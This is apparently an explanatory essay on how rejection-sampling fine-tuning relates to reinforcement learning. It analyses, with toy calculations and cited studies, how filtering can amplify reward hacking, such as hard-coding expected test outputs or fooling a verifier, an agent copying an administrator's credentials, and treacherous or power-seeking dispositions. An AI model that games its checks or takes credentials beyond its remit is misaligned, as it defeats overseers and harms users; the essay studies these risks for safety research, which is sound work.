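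Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, apply the bound to language models and then tighten it by restoring an importance weight. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes this weight as the current probability divided by the reference probability, and gives its clipping range as 0.2 to 1.8. Clipping the weight controls the noise. The title of Qin and Springenberg's paper overstates their result, because a method that maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement learning objective is related to reinforcement learning, but its updates can differ a lot from the policy gradient once the model has moved away from the reference.

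### Penalizing failures on old data

With fresh samples, it makes no difference on average whether training ignores failed answers or pushes them down. With old samples it makes a large difference. Le Roux and colleagues consider rewards of +1 and −1 on samples from an old policy, with no importance weights. The training then maximizes

Σ π_old · log π (over approved answers) − Σ π_old · log π (over failed answers).

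The first sum can't exceed zero, because no probability exceeds 1. The second part has no upper limit, because −log π goes to infinity as the probability of a failed answer approaches zero. In the three-answer example, cutting the probability of C from 0.001 to 0.000001 improves the acceptance rate by less than 0.001 but improves this objective by about 4.1, and the next thousandfold cut adds about 4.1 more.

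Fresh sampling prevents this because C stops appearing in the batch as it becomes rare, so the push against it fades. A stored batch still contains just as many copies of C, and each one pushes C's logit down by 1 − π(C), which is almost 1 by then. In a real model, that logit depends on parameters shared with other answers, so the continued push damages those answers too. Le Roux and colleagues saw accuracy rise at first and then collapse, with mostly malformed output by the end.

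Dropping the failed answers removes the unbounded term and leaves a cross-entropy loss with a definite minimum. That is why rejection-sampling fine-tuning can take thousands of updates on one batch when a naive policy gradient can't. A policy gradient that ignores failures is equally stable, so the stability doesn't depend on whether the method counts as imitation or reinforcement learning.

The same analysis shows how a baseline affects training on old data. Subtracting a baseline b from the rewards adds −b · E_old[∇ log π] to the update, where E_old is the average over the old policy's answers. This average gradient is zero only if the old and current policies agree. Otherwise it points in the direction that reduces the KL divergence from the old policy to the current one, so a positive baseline pushes the model away from its old behavior. Filtering amounts to a baseline of −1 on these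 rewards, and because that baseline is negative, filtering on old data implicitly pulls the model toward the old policy. Le Roux and colleagues regard this pull as a drawback because it limits how far the model can improve before it needs new samples, but it may be a benefit for someone worried about a model drifting into strange behavior.

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE keeps the failed answers but multiplies each one's gradient by π/π_old, capped at 1. This part of the update is an importance-weighted policy gradient, so the penalty on a failed answer fades as the answer becomes rare, much as it would with fresh samples. Approved answers keep their full weight, as they do in supervised fine-tuning on filtered samples.

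### KL penalties, clipping and picking the best answer

Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before training. The objective becomes p − β · KL(π‖π_ref), where β sets the strength of the penalty. The effective reward is then 1 − β · ln(π/π_ref) for an approved answer and −β · ln(π/π_ref) for a failed one, so it is no longer binary. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of every approved answer by e^(1/β), then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one.

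With β = 0.5, the three-answer model would end with an acceptance rate of about 0.83, and with β = 0.1 the rate would exceed 0.999. A stays exactly three times as likely as B in both cases. As the KL penalty weakens and β approaches zero, the optimum approaches 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B, which is the same endpoint as fine-tuning to completion on one old batch of approved answers. Reinforcement learning with no KL penalty has no fixed endpoint, because every policy that gives only approved answers is optimal, whatever the balance between A and B.

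Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, uses clipping to limit how much a policy can gain from one batch. It ignores an approved answer once its probability has risen by more than a set fraction since sampling, and a failed answer once its probability has fallen by more than that fraction. With a fraction of 0.2, answer A would stop contributing above 0.36, and C below 0.48. Implementations for language models usually apply the rule to each token. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning doesn't clip, so it can move the model much further on a single batch.

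If the reference model also produced the samples, clipping and the KL penalty have no effect until the policy has moved away from that model. At the first update after sampling, every probability ratio equals 1, so none is clipped, and the KL divergence is at its minimum, where its gradient is zero.

Keeping only the best approved answer to each prompt changes the objective. If a developer keeps one approved answer per prompt at random, the expected gradient is the same as when averaging over all of them. But Corrêa and colleagues kept the plan with the fewest steps, and broke ties by choosing the trace with the fewest reasoning tokens. Suppose the shortcut B is shorter than the sound answer A, and the developer draws eight samples. B enters the training set whenever it appears, with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 0.57. A enters only if it appears and B doesn't, with probability 0.9⁸ − 0.6⁸,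 or about 0.41.

| Selection rule, 8 samples | Share of A in training set | Share of B in training set | Expected push on logits of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one approved answer at random | 75% | 25% | (0.44, 0.15, −0.59) |
| Keep the shortest approved answer | 42% | 58% | (0.12, 0.47, −0.59) |

The wrong answer loses just as much probability under either rule, so the verifier's acceptance rate would look much the same early in training. The rules differ in which approved answer they favor. Drawing more samples strengthens this effect, and with 32 samples B would enter the training set about 97% of the time.

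The tie-break rule acts as a second reward, though a developer may not think of it as one. Corrêa and colleagues tried keeping several traces per task and breaking ties randomly, and both gave worse results, so a developer has a practical reason to select this strictly. They also expect users to select similarly, by adopting solutions that are simple or elegant as well as correct.

### Human demonstrations as a policy gradient

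So far the model itself, or an earlier version of it, has written the answers. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses answers from outside, such as a textbook's solutions. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, show that this too has the form of a policy gradient. Let y\* be the demonstrator's answer to prompt x. The fine-tuning update follows ∇ log π(y\*|x). To turn this into an average over the model's own answers, write 1[y = y\*] for a quantity that is 1 if y is the demonstrated answer and 0 otherwise, then multiply and divide by π(y|x):

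∇ log π(y\*|x) = Σ π(y|x) · (1[y = y\*]/π(y|x)) · ∇ log π(y|x), summed over all answers y.

The right-hand side is the REINFORCE gradient with the reward 1[y = y\*]/π(y|x). This reward is nonzero only when the model reproduces the demonstration word for word, and it is larger when the model was less likely to do so. If the model gives y\* a probability of 0.01, the reward for producing it is 100. This is the log p objective again, with a verifier that accepts only y\*.

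Wu and colleagues argue that the factor 1/π is much of the reason supervised fine-tuning tends to generalize worse than reinforcement learning. To correct for it, their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, multiplies the loss on each token by the probability the model gives that token. For a whole answer, multiplying by π(y\*|x) would turn ∇ log π(y\*|x) into ∇π(y\*|x), which changes the objective from log p to p. On five mathematics benchmarks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 15.9% before fine-tuning, 18.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

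Zhu and colleagues point out that the remedy concentrates training on demonstrations that are already likely under the model, making them even more likely. On medical questions, with 10,000 training examples, it left a model 2.2 points below its starting accuracy, while adding a KL penalty produced a gain of 10.7 points. *GFT* (Gan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same rewriting but applies the correction only to tokens whose probability is below a threshold. None of this shows that copying a textbook is reinforcement learning, and Wu and colleagues call the rewriting only "a theoretical lens".

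The rewriting raises an objection to the whole comparison. If copying human text is also a policy gradient, knowing that rejection-sampling fine-tuning is one tells us very little. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) adds to this doubt by proving that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that infer a reward from demonstrations. With enough freedom in choosing the reward, almost any update can be written as a policy gradient.

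The objection is right that the form of the gradient settles nothing, but the two equalities need very different rewards. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the reward is the verifier's mark, which is defined independently of the equation and the model's probabilities. For ordinary fine-tuning, the reward has to contain 1/π, which changes at every update and is there only to cancel the π in front of it. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts instead from a reinforcement learning gradient and replaces the model's own successes with an expert's answers. It acknowledges that the result is not an algebraic identity, because the substitution changes where the answers come from.

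If a verifier approved everything, training on fresh samples from the model would have an expected gradient of E[∇ log π], which is zero. The model would drift at random, and no behavior would become more likely on average. Training on human answers with the same verifier would still move the model toward those answers at full strength. So the verifier supplies the entire direction of the update in rejection-sampling fine-tuning, while the demonstrator supplies it in ordinary fine-tuning. Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) put this difference in the title of their article, *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*.

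Corrêa and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one. On 1,000 block-stacking problems, their model solved 52 before training and 154 after five generations with filtering. Without filtering, it solved about 79. They attribute the unfiltered gain to better command of the problem format and more reliable instruction-following. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.6, which makes probable tokens more probable than they are under the policy itself, so even the unfiltered traces may have pulled the model toward its own most common answers.

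The source of the answers also limits what training can reinforce. Davis and Recht observe that one could in principle do supervised learning by sampling until the model produces the demonstrated answer. For a particular 200-token textbook solution, which a model might give a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, that would take about 5 × 10²¹ attempts. A demonstrator can therefore teach a model things it would never have found, while filtering can only reinforce what the model already does some of the time. But filtering can reinforce an approved answer that no person would have written, which ordinary fine-tuning would not reward.

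Many real datasets fall between these cases. A developer may use a verifier to select among human-written answers, or a stronger model may write the answers. For each question, Gan and colleagues train on one expert demonstration, three answers from a larger model and four from the model itself, with a reward for each. No single label fits that procedure, but we can still say who wrote each answer and what selected it.

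## What repeated filtering does to a model in theory

The model produced by one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning generates the answers for the next, so small selection effects can build up. How they build up depends on how closely each round fits the approved answers, and the math is simplest when the fit is perfect.

### One round with a perfect fit

Suppose a developer draws unlimited samples on a prompt x and trains until the model reproduces the distribution of the approved answers exactly. The new policy gives each approved answer the probability

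π′(y|x) = π(y|x)/p

and each failed answer zero. This is just the formula for a conditional probability. The new model behaves as the old one did on the occasions when it passed. For the earlier prompt with a sound answer A (0.3), a shortcut B (0.1) and a wrong answer C (0.6), the acceptance rate rises from 0.4 to 1, but A is still three times as likely as B.

Every answer the new model gives is 1/p times as likely as before, so its KL divergence from the old model is ln(1/p). This is 0.92 nats for p = 0.4 and 3.0 nats for p = 0.05, so the model changes more on harder prompts.

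No other policy that always passes is as close to the old one. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, prove this by splitting the divergence into two parts. If q is any policy that gives only approved answers, then

KL(q‖π) = KL(q‖π′) − ln p.

The last term does not depend on q, and KL(q‖π′) is zero only when q equals π′. In the example, the KL divergence from the old model is 0.92 nats for the 3:1 mixture, 1.20 for a policy that always answers A, and 2.30 for one that always answers B.

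A second perfect round on the same prompt changes nothing, because every answer already passes. Further rounds matter only if the developer adds new prompts, changes the verifier, or stops each round before the fit is complete. In real training runs, developers usually do at least one of these.

### The projection theorem and small steps

Shenfeld and colleagues extend this result to whole training runs. They describe training as alternating between two steps. The first conditions the current policy on approval, which gives the nearest distribution that always passes. The second finds the policy that best imitates this distribution, among those the network can represent. They prove that repeating these steps leads to the policy closest to the starting model among representable policies that always pass. They use this to explain why reinforcement learning disturbed their models' existing abilities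 less than supervised fine-tuning did.

The proof assumes that the second move is exact every time, or at least that the shortfalls have a finite sum. It also assumes that the representable policies form an exponential family, which includes softmax policies with one free logit per answer. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network's policies generally don't form one, so real training may not converge exactly to the nearest policy.

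The assumption of an exact fit can fail even without a neural network, because a REINFORCE update takes only one step toward the approved answers before the target distribution changes. The three-answer model has one free logit per answer, so it meets the condition on the model family, and we can isolate the effect of step size.

The expected push on A's logit, z_A, is π(A) · (1 − p), and on B's logit, z_B, it is π(B) · (1 − p). Both answers pass every time, but the model produces A more often, so A gets the larger push. This makes A even more common, so it gets the larger push again. For very small steps, the logits rise in the ratio π(A) to π(B), so e^(−z_B) − e^(−z_A) stays constant. It starts at 10 − 3.33 = 6.67, so e^(z_B) can never exceed 1/6.67, or 0.15, while e^(z_A) grows without limit. B's share of the approved answers therefore falls toward zero.

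| Acceptance rate p | A's share of approved answers, small gradient steps | Ratio A:B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (start) | 75% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 89% | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 96% | 24 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 74 |

The theorem's conclusion therefore fails in this example. Small steps lead to a policy that always answers A, which is 1.20 nats from the starting policy, rather than to the 3:1 mixture, which is 0.92 nats away. The example does not meet the theorem's condition on shortfalls. Late in training, the wrong answer's probability and the shortfall at each step both shrink roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, so the sum of the shortfalls is infinite.

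Rejection-sampling fine-tuning follows the same path as REINFORCE if the developer resamples after every small update, because their updates point in the same direction. If the developer trains to completion on each large batch, the ratio stays at 3:1. So the version closer to REINFORCE ends up further from the original model, at least in this toy setting. At an acceptance rate of 0.99, its divergence is about 1.02 nats, compared with 0.86 nats for a policy that keeps the ratio.

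Small steps favored the sound answer by coincidence. If the shortcut had started at 0.3 and the sound answer at 0.1, the shortcut would make up 96% of approved answers by the time p reached 0.99. The research group Geodesic uses "rich-get-richer dynamics" to describe one of the main ideas in *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, which is about how the starting model affects what reinforcement learning produces.

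Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, prove a related result for multi-step reasoning. In their model, a line of reasoning is a path through a tree, and a path is hard if it includes at least one step that the pretrained model rarely takes. For example, a model can compare 3.9 with 3.11 digit by digit from the left, which is common, or by doing the arithmetic, which is rare. Both methods give the right result here, but only the arithmetic works for a question like whether 0.8 + 3.1 exceeds 2.11 + 1.0. Bu and colleagues show that REINFORCE without a KL penalty eventually pushes the probability of every hard path arbitrarily close to zero. The trained model then fails questions that only a hard path can solve, although the original model sometimes got them right. They also prove that leaving out easy questions or adding a KL penalty helps preserve the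 hard paths.

Their theorem also covers RAFT (another name for rejection-sampling fine-tuning), but they differentiate through the sampling as well as the log-probability. This multiplies the gradient of each step by 1 + log π, where π is the step's probability. The factor is negative when π is below about 0.37, so training would make such a step less likely even in an approved answer. Ordinary fine-tuning treats the samples as fixed text, so it has no such factor. The REINFORCE part of the theorem is therefore the part that applies to filtering with fresh samples.

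Chance also matters when batches are small. Suppose three answers pass and the toy model fits those three exactly. B is missing from the batch with probability 0.75³, or about 42%, and the model then never produces B again. A is missing about 1.6% of the time. A's share stays at 75% on average, but if the developer keeps refitting to small batches, one answer eventually takes over completely, a process biologists call genetic drift. A takes over in three quarters of such runs and B in the rest, even though the verifier gives both the same reward.

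### How much one round can amplify a bad behavior

Conditioning on approval also limits how much damage a round can do. Take any behavior that shows up in answers, such as hard-coding the output that a test expects, and write π(bad) for the probability that an answer from the old model shows it. After a perfect round,

π′(bad) = π(bad and approved)/p ≤ π(bad)/p.

The inequality holds because the share of answers that are both bad and approved can't exceed the share that are bad. If 1 in 10,000 answers shows the behavior and the acceptance rate is 5%, then at most 1 in 500 shows it after the round. The rate gets that high only if the verifier approves every bad answer. If the verifier rejects nine in ten of them, the new rate is 1 in 5,000. If it approves 5% of them, the same as its overall acceptance rate, the rate stays at 1 in 10,000.

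The bound covers even bad behaviors that nobody has thought of, as long as the original model rarely shows them. It is loosest on the hardest prompts, where an acceptance rate of 0.001 allows a behavior to become up to 1,000 times as likely.

Jessica Taylor proved a similar guarantee in 2016 for what she called quantilizers. A quantilizer is a hypothetical AI system that ranks the actions in some trusted distribution, such as the things a person might plausibly do, by expected utility. It then picks at random from the top fraction q instead of always choosing the highest-ranked action. For any measure of harm that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution. If the utility is 1 for approved answers and 0 for the rest, and q equals p, a quantilizer over the model's answers has the same distribution as the model after a perfect round.

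The two differ in what they start from. A designer of a quantilizer chooses q, and chooses a source that is safe to sample from. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the difficulty of the prompts determines p, and the source is the model itself. After the first round, the source for the second round is a model that has already been through selection. Its rate of bad behavior may be up to 1/p₁ times the original rate, and the second round may multiply that by up to 1/p₂. After k rounds the guarantee is only

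π_k(bad) ≤ π₀(bad)/(p₁ · p₂ · … · p_k).

With an acceptance rate of 0.05 in every round, the bound for a behavior that starts at 1 in 10,000 rises to 1 in 500 after one round, 1 in 25 after two, and 80% after three. After the fourth round it exceeds 100% and no longer limits the behavior. With an acceptance rate of 0.5, the bound stays below 100% for 13 rounds. On a log scale, the behavior starts ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats below certainty, and each round with acceptance rate p reduces that gap by at most −ln p, which is 3.0 nats when p is 0.05.

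On a fixed set of prompts with a fixed verifier, the later acceptance rates are all 1 after a perfect round, so the product stops growing. The bounds multiply when each round brings new prompts that the model often fails. Even then, the formula assumes that the model behaves on the new prompts as it did at the end of training on the old ones. The algebra doesn't rule out a habit that is rare on the first set of prompts and common on the second.

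The bound also depends on how the developer selects and fits:

- Keeping only the shortest approved answer out of eight took the shortcut B from 10% to 58% in the earlier example. That is a factor of 5.8, when 1/p is only 2.5. For rules that keep one answer out of N, the limit is roughly N, because the kept answer can be bad only if at least one of the N was.
- Small gradient steps can break the bound for common behaviors. At an acceptance rate of 0.99, A has gone from 30% to 95%, a factor of 3.2.
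- For small batches the bound holds only on average. A batch of three approved answers that happens to include a bad one gives a perfectly fitted model a bad-behavior rate of one in three.

This guarantee is still useful for a single round on a large batch, with a plain yes-or-no filter and a reasonable acceptance rate. It is much less informative about a long run on increasingly difficult tasks.

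### How a disposition spreads across new prompts

So far an answer has belonged to one prompt. Training also changes habits that show up on many prompts, such as checking a calculation twice or working out what the grader wants to see. Call such a habit a disposition. Suppose a share s of the model's answers come from the disposition, that these pass with probability a_D, and that all other answers pass with probability a_O. The overall acceptance rate is

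p = s · a_D + (1 − s) · a_O.

Of all the answers, a fraction s · a_D both come from the disposition and pass. Among the approved answers, the disposition's share is therefore

s′ = s · a_D/p.

Filtering multiplies the disposition's share of the answers, s, by its acceptance rate divided by the average acceptance rate, which gives a new share, s′. If the model fits the approved answers and carries the disposition over to the next set of prompts at the same rate, the next round starts at s′. Each round then multiplies the odds, s/(1 − s), by a_D/a_O, where a_D is the acceptance rate of answers with the disposition and a_O is the rate for the others.

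Suppose the disposition starts at 2% and passes 90% of the time, against 30% for other answers. The odds then triple each round.

| Rounds completed | Share of answers from the disposition | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 31% |
| 1 | 5.8% | 33% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 39% |
| 3 | 35.5% | 51% |
| 4 | 62.3% | 67% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 80% |

The acceptance rate rises only because the mixture of answers changes, and neither kind of answer improves. A developer who watched only that rate would see a model getting better at its tasks. If the disposition is double-checking, this is what the developer wanted, but the same arithmetic applies if the disposition is a method of fooling the verifier.

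The disposition's spread depends heavily on the size of its advantage. If it passed 35% of the time instead of 90%, it would need about 25 rounds to make up half of all answers. If it passed as often as other answers, its share would stay at 2% on average. A filter therefore does not systematically favor or disfavor a hidden motive that has no effect on approval.

A rare disposition spreads much more slowly at first under small gradient steps than under training to completion on each batch. A perfect round triples the disposition's odds whether its share s is 2% or 50%. If the model chooses between the disposition and its alternative with one logit each, a REINFORCE step raises the log-odds in proportion to s(1 − s), which is about 13 times smaller at 2% than at 50%. A rare disposition can therefore stay rare for a long time under REINFORCE and then spread quickly.

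The calculation is a special case of the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the equation for language models. Let ω be the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of an answer. Then

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, trait) + E[ω · change in the trait of a given answer].

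Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait gain probability. The second term is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. It can be nonzero for traits measured inside the network, because an update may change how the model represents them. In a perfect round, ω is 1/p for approved answers and 0 for the rest. With the numbers above, the covariance is 0.058 − 0.020 = 0.038, the same gain as in the first row of the table.

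The assumption that most needs evidence is that habits carry over between prompts, and Soubki and colleagues provide some. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic, using a method much like GRPO. Each prompt included a suggested answer from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Every update used 16 new questions. When the suggestions were right at least half the time in training, the trained models followed almost every wrong suggestion on a separate set of 512 questions. So a habit that was rewarded on some problems carried over to others of the same kind, even where it gave the wrong answer. This is a weaker form of carry-over than from arithmetic to, say, writing software.

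The running total of the covariance estimates closely matched the measured change in the habit, which is good evidence that the estimates work on real models. They don't forecast the change, however, because the Price equation holds for any change in probabilities, and computing ω requires the model from both before and after the update. The calculation with s, a_D and a_O does give forecasts, but it assumes that the two acceptance rates stay fixed.

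Ordinary answers may well improve too. If their success rate rose by 15 percentage points per round, from 30% to 90%, the disposition would gain less each round and level off at about 18%. *Physics of RL*, an essay, presents a toy model of this competition in which both kinds of answer improve with practice. The disposition it considers is reward-seeking, which means reasoning about the grading process and then acting on that reasoning. In a single environment, reward-seeking wins if it starts with a higher success rate and the alternative doesn't catch up too quickly, or if it improves much faster. The model doesn't account for reward-seeking answers also getting better as the model being trained gets better at the task itself, and the essay describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic.

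Variety in the training tasks strengthens dispositions that work everywhere. In an example with five rounds of filtering, each in a different environment, two habits start at 2% and triple their odds in every round where they help. A trick that works in only one environment reaches 5.8% after one tripling, while a general habit that carries over fully reaches 83.2% after five. If all five rounds had taken place in the trick's own environment, the two would have done equally well. If only half of each gain in log-odds reached the next environment, the general habit would end at 24%. In the simulations in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking needs more varied training to win out when it starts out rarer, but enough variety can make up for a very low starting rate.

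In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been qualitative. The framework concerns reinforcement learning, but the five-round calculation uses only filtering and imitation, so a trait can spread this way without a reinforcement learning algorithm.

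### Long tasks

An agent that fixes a program or books a trip takes many actions before anyone checks the result. Let s now stand for a state, meaning everything that has happened in the task so far, and a for the action the model takes next. An episode is one complete attempt, and the verifier approves or rejects the whole episode. Two quantities from reinforcement learning describe the model's prospects along the way:

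- V(s) is the probability that an episode that has reached state s will end in approval, if the model goes on acting as it does now.
- Q(s,a) is the same probability if the model takes action a in state s and then goes on acting as it does now.

Consider all the episodes that pass through s. In a fraction π(a|s) of them the model takes action a, and a fraction Q(s,a) of those eventually pass. So π(a|s) · Q(s,a) of the visits to s involve a and lead to approval, while V(s) of all the visits lead to approval. After filtering out the failed episodes, the share of the remaining visits in which the model took a is

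π′(a|s) = π(a|s) · Q(s,a)/V(s).

A model that fits the approved episodes perfectly acts according to π′. *The Applicability Limits of Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning*, a technical note, derives this formula and uses it to examine whether filtering always helps. Its author first expected that filtering would not always help, because a model trained only on successes might learn to treat lucky outcomes as results of its own actions.

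In theory, filtering with binary rewards never makes the policy worse. If the model takes one action from π′ and then acts as before, its chance of success is the average of Q² under the old policy, divided by V. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, and the average of Q is V, so the result is at least V²/V = V. The policy improvement theorem then extends this to a model that follows π′ throughout. Lucky successes don't undermine the result, because an action that succeeds by luck 40% of the time still has a 40% success rate.

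The guarantee no longer holds if the developer turns a graded reward into a yes-or-no filter. *The Applicability Limits of Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning* gives an example with two actions, which the model initially takes equally often. One always earns 0.1, and the other is a gamble that earns +1 or −1 with equal probability. A filter that requires a reward above 0.5 keeps only the winning gambles. The trained model always gambles, and its average reward falls from 0.05 to zero. A developer who trained a trading agent on its most profitable days would run the same risk.

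When a model writes text without outside tools, each action is a token and the next state is the text so far plus that token. The action fully determines the next state, so Q(s,a) equals V of the next state. When we multiply the factors Q/V along an approved answer, each Q cancels the next V, leaving 1/p, the factor for the whole answer. Fitting every token separately therefore gives the same model as conditioning whole answers on approval. When an agent acts in an unpredictable environment, the factors don't cancel this way, and even a perfectly fitted model may still fail sometimes.

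The formula matters for safety because it shows that the choice of training data can strengthen an action for its later consequences, even though the cross-entropy loss on each token depends only on the probability the model gave that token. Suppose an agent has a task of 60 steps. In 2% of episodes it begins by copying an administrator's credentials, and those episodes pass 90% of the time because the credentials remove obstacles near the end. The other episodes pass 30% of the time. V is then 0.312 at the first step, and one perfect round raises the share of episodes that begin with the theft to 0.02 · 0.9/0.312, or 5.8%. Copying the credentials brings no reward at step 1, so this increase is due entirely to what happens dozens of steps later.

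REINFORCE strengthens early actions for the same reason. The expected push derived earlier for the first step of an answer applies at every state, with Q(s,a) and V(s) in place of the two acceptance rates. Neither method requires the model to plan ahead when it acts. A model could copy credentials out of habit, and training would strengthen that habit as much as it would a deliberate plan.

Later rounds can make an early action more valuable. At first the model might copy the credentials but rarely use them successfully, which keeps Q low for the theft. If training in later rounds makes it better at using administrator access, that Q rises, and the next round of filtering favors the theft more strongly.

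The length of an episode limits how far ahead this selection can reach. An action gets no credit for benefits that arrive after the verifier has scored the episode. A developer who checked each step separately, and kept steps based on that check alone, would select steps for immediate approval rather than for their eventual effects. The horizon therefore depends on what the verifier scores, and a developer can lengthen it from one step to a whole project without changing the loss function.

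## Arguments that imitation is safer than reinforcement learning

Filtering and imitation together can strengthen an agent's first action because of its effects 60 steps later, so the cross-entropy loss alone can't make imitation safe. Most people who argue for imitation appeal instead to the demonstrator, the origin of a model's competence, or what the training signal depends on. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning does well on some of these criteria and badly on others, and how it does on each can change from one round to the next.

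### The demonstrator as a limit

The simplest argument is that an imitator won't deliberately do things its demonstrator wouldn't do, whereas a model trained for reward may find creative and harmful ways to get it. The argument doesn't depend on a theory of deception or of how goals form. Cohen and Hutter make a version of it for human imitators.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an advanced imitator would go wrong anyway. One, which they trace to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that accurate prediction requires choosing where to direct attention. A strong predictor might therefore contain a goal-directed "subagent" that makes these choices, and the subagent could best serve its goal by seizing control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that a subagent acts on its beliefs about what its actions do. So far, its actions have only affected a computation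 that finished before anything reached the outside world, and the simplest theory that fits this experience is that they have no outside effects. A subagent that believes this theory has no reason to attempt a takeover.

The reply is weaker for an agent that trains on its own episodes, because the training text then records the model's own commands, each followed by its effect on a real computer. A theory that includes outside effects would explain that record better than one that leaves them out.

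In an online discussion of Cohen and Hutter's paper, one critic objected that no human has taken control of humanity because none has been able to, so we have no data on what a person with that ability would do. A defender answered that few people keep taking risks for more power once they are rich, and that a good imitator would share this trait. The critic also thought imitators were probably safe, but because they won't become that powerful rather than because they have human motives. Another reader pointed out that some people want a large part of humanity dead, so safety depends a lot on who the demonstrators are. The forum post *how would a language model become goal directed* similarly claims that imitation carries little risk as long as the model imitates someone aligned.

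These arguments depend on the demonstrator staying the same and on our knowing something about how it behaves. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the demonstrator is the model from the previous round with its failures removed. That may be good enough in the first round if the starting model imitates people well, because its approved answers are then things a person might have written. If p is the fraction of the model's answers that are approved, a round of training that matches the approved answers exactly makes no answer more than 1/p times as likely. But by the tenth round, the demonstrator has been shaped by nine earlier rounds of selection and may no longer behave much like a person.

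Training on human demonstrations also corrects a model that has drifted from human behavior, while training on the model's own filtered outputs may not. Suppose 2% of human solutions to a programming task hard-code the outputs that the tests expect, but 20% of a model's solutions do. Training on the human solutions pushes the logit for hard-coding by 0.02 − 0.20 = −0.18, back toward the human rate. Now suppose the developer trains the same model with the same loss function, but on its own solutions after filtering. If 90% of hard-coded solutions pass the filter and 30% of the others do, hard-coding makes up 43% of the approved set, and training pushes the logit by 0.43 − 0.20 = +0.23, further from the human rate.

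Developers usually accept this because they want the model to perform better than the demonstrator. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) points out that there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to generalize beyond the level of the people it imitates.

### Human competence and human dispositions

A model that learned its skills from people may also have picked up their habits and motives. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI built on brain-like algorithms, develops this argument in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025). Pretraining, in which a language model first learns to predict a huge body of mostly human text, turns observations directly into behavior. If people write "a" in some context, the model comes to write "a" there. By contrast, a person who watches a stranger join a queue learns that joining is possible, but joins only if they have a reason to.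 Byrnes expects an agent built purely on reinforcement learning to take the same detached view of everything people do, and by default to treat them as a resource to manipulate. A pretrained model copies what people do, and decent behavior in human text usually isn't a cover for later betrayal.

Byrnes sorts a model's behavior into nice behavior that stays nice, nice behavior that would turn into betrayal given the opportunity, and behavior that is incoherent or bad-tempered. If the shares are 60%, 3% and 37%, selecting for niceness removes the third kind and leaves about 95% and 5%. Raters can't tell the first two kinds apart, so the ratio between them stays at 20 to 1. Byrnes expects that selecting for success at tasks, by any available means, would shift that ratio toward treachery. His reasons are partly theoretical, but he also cites reports from heavy users that reasoning models lied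 and cheated more than the previous generation. He notes that early training environments had bugs that let models succeed by cheating.

This argument applies regardless of how the selection changes the parameters. A filter that keeps whatever passes a test suite selects for success, just as a policy gradient on the same tests does.

Still, a filtered model inherits a good deal of human competence from its starting point. Byrnes gives a partly made-up example of a hard proof that a randomly initialized network would write with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. Pretraining raises this to 0.1%, tuning on human or AI feedback to 1%, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers to 30%. On a log scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement. Post-training still raises the probability by a factor of 300, which is enough to take a disposition from 1 in 1,000 answers to 3 in 10. Byrnes says that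 concern should rise if developers scale up the reinforcement learning stage far enough.

In a follow-up, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence, Byrnes argues that the only workable explanations for an AI's impressive feats are imitation of people and consequentialism, meaning a search for actions that bring about desired results. In the comments he imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, then opening it to find new sciences and technologies. The models would need some rule for deciding which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks the rule would have to depend on what works, and that over the centuries it would dilute the influence of pretraining to almost nothing.

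Expert iteration is a small version of that box, with the verifier as the rule. A commenter objected that human inventors also keep what works and aren't ruthless, so a model that imitated the whole process of invention might keep human motives too. That is possible, and in early rounds a filter mostly chooses among human ways of solving a problem. But once selection starts to make those ways less common, the filter does nothing to restore them, so a developer who wants them to last has to keep mixing in human text.

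### Detailed targets and sparse rewards

Suppose an engineer wants a simulated robot to walk. She could record a person walking and train the robot to match every joint angle at every moment, or she could give a reward of 1 whenever the robot ends up far from where it started. If the second approach works at all, the robot may learn something that looks nothing like walking, such as exploiting an error in the physics simulation to launch itself through the air. Detailed demonstrations specify most of the method, whereas a sparse reward, which arrives rarely and depends only on whether the whole attempt succeeded, leaves the method open.

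A 200-token human solution to which the model gives probability e⁻⁵⁰ carries about 72 bits of information about how to answer. A pass-or-fail mark carries at most 1 bit on average, and about 0.29 bits when 5% of samples are accepted.

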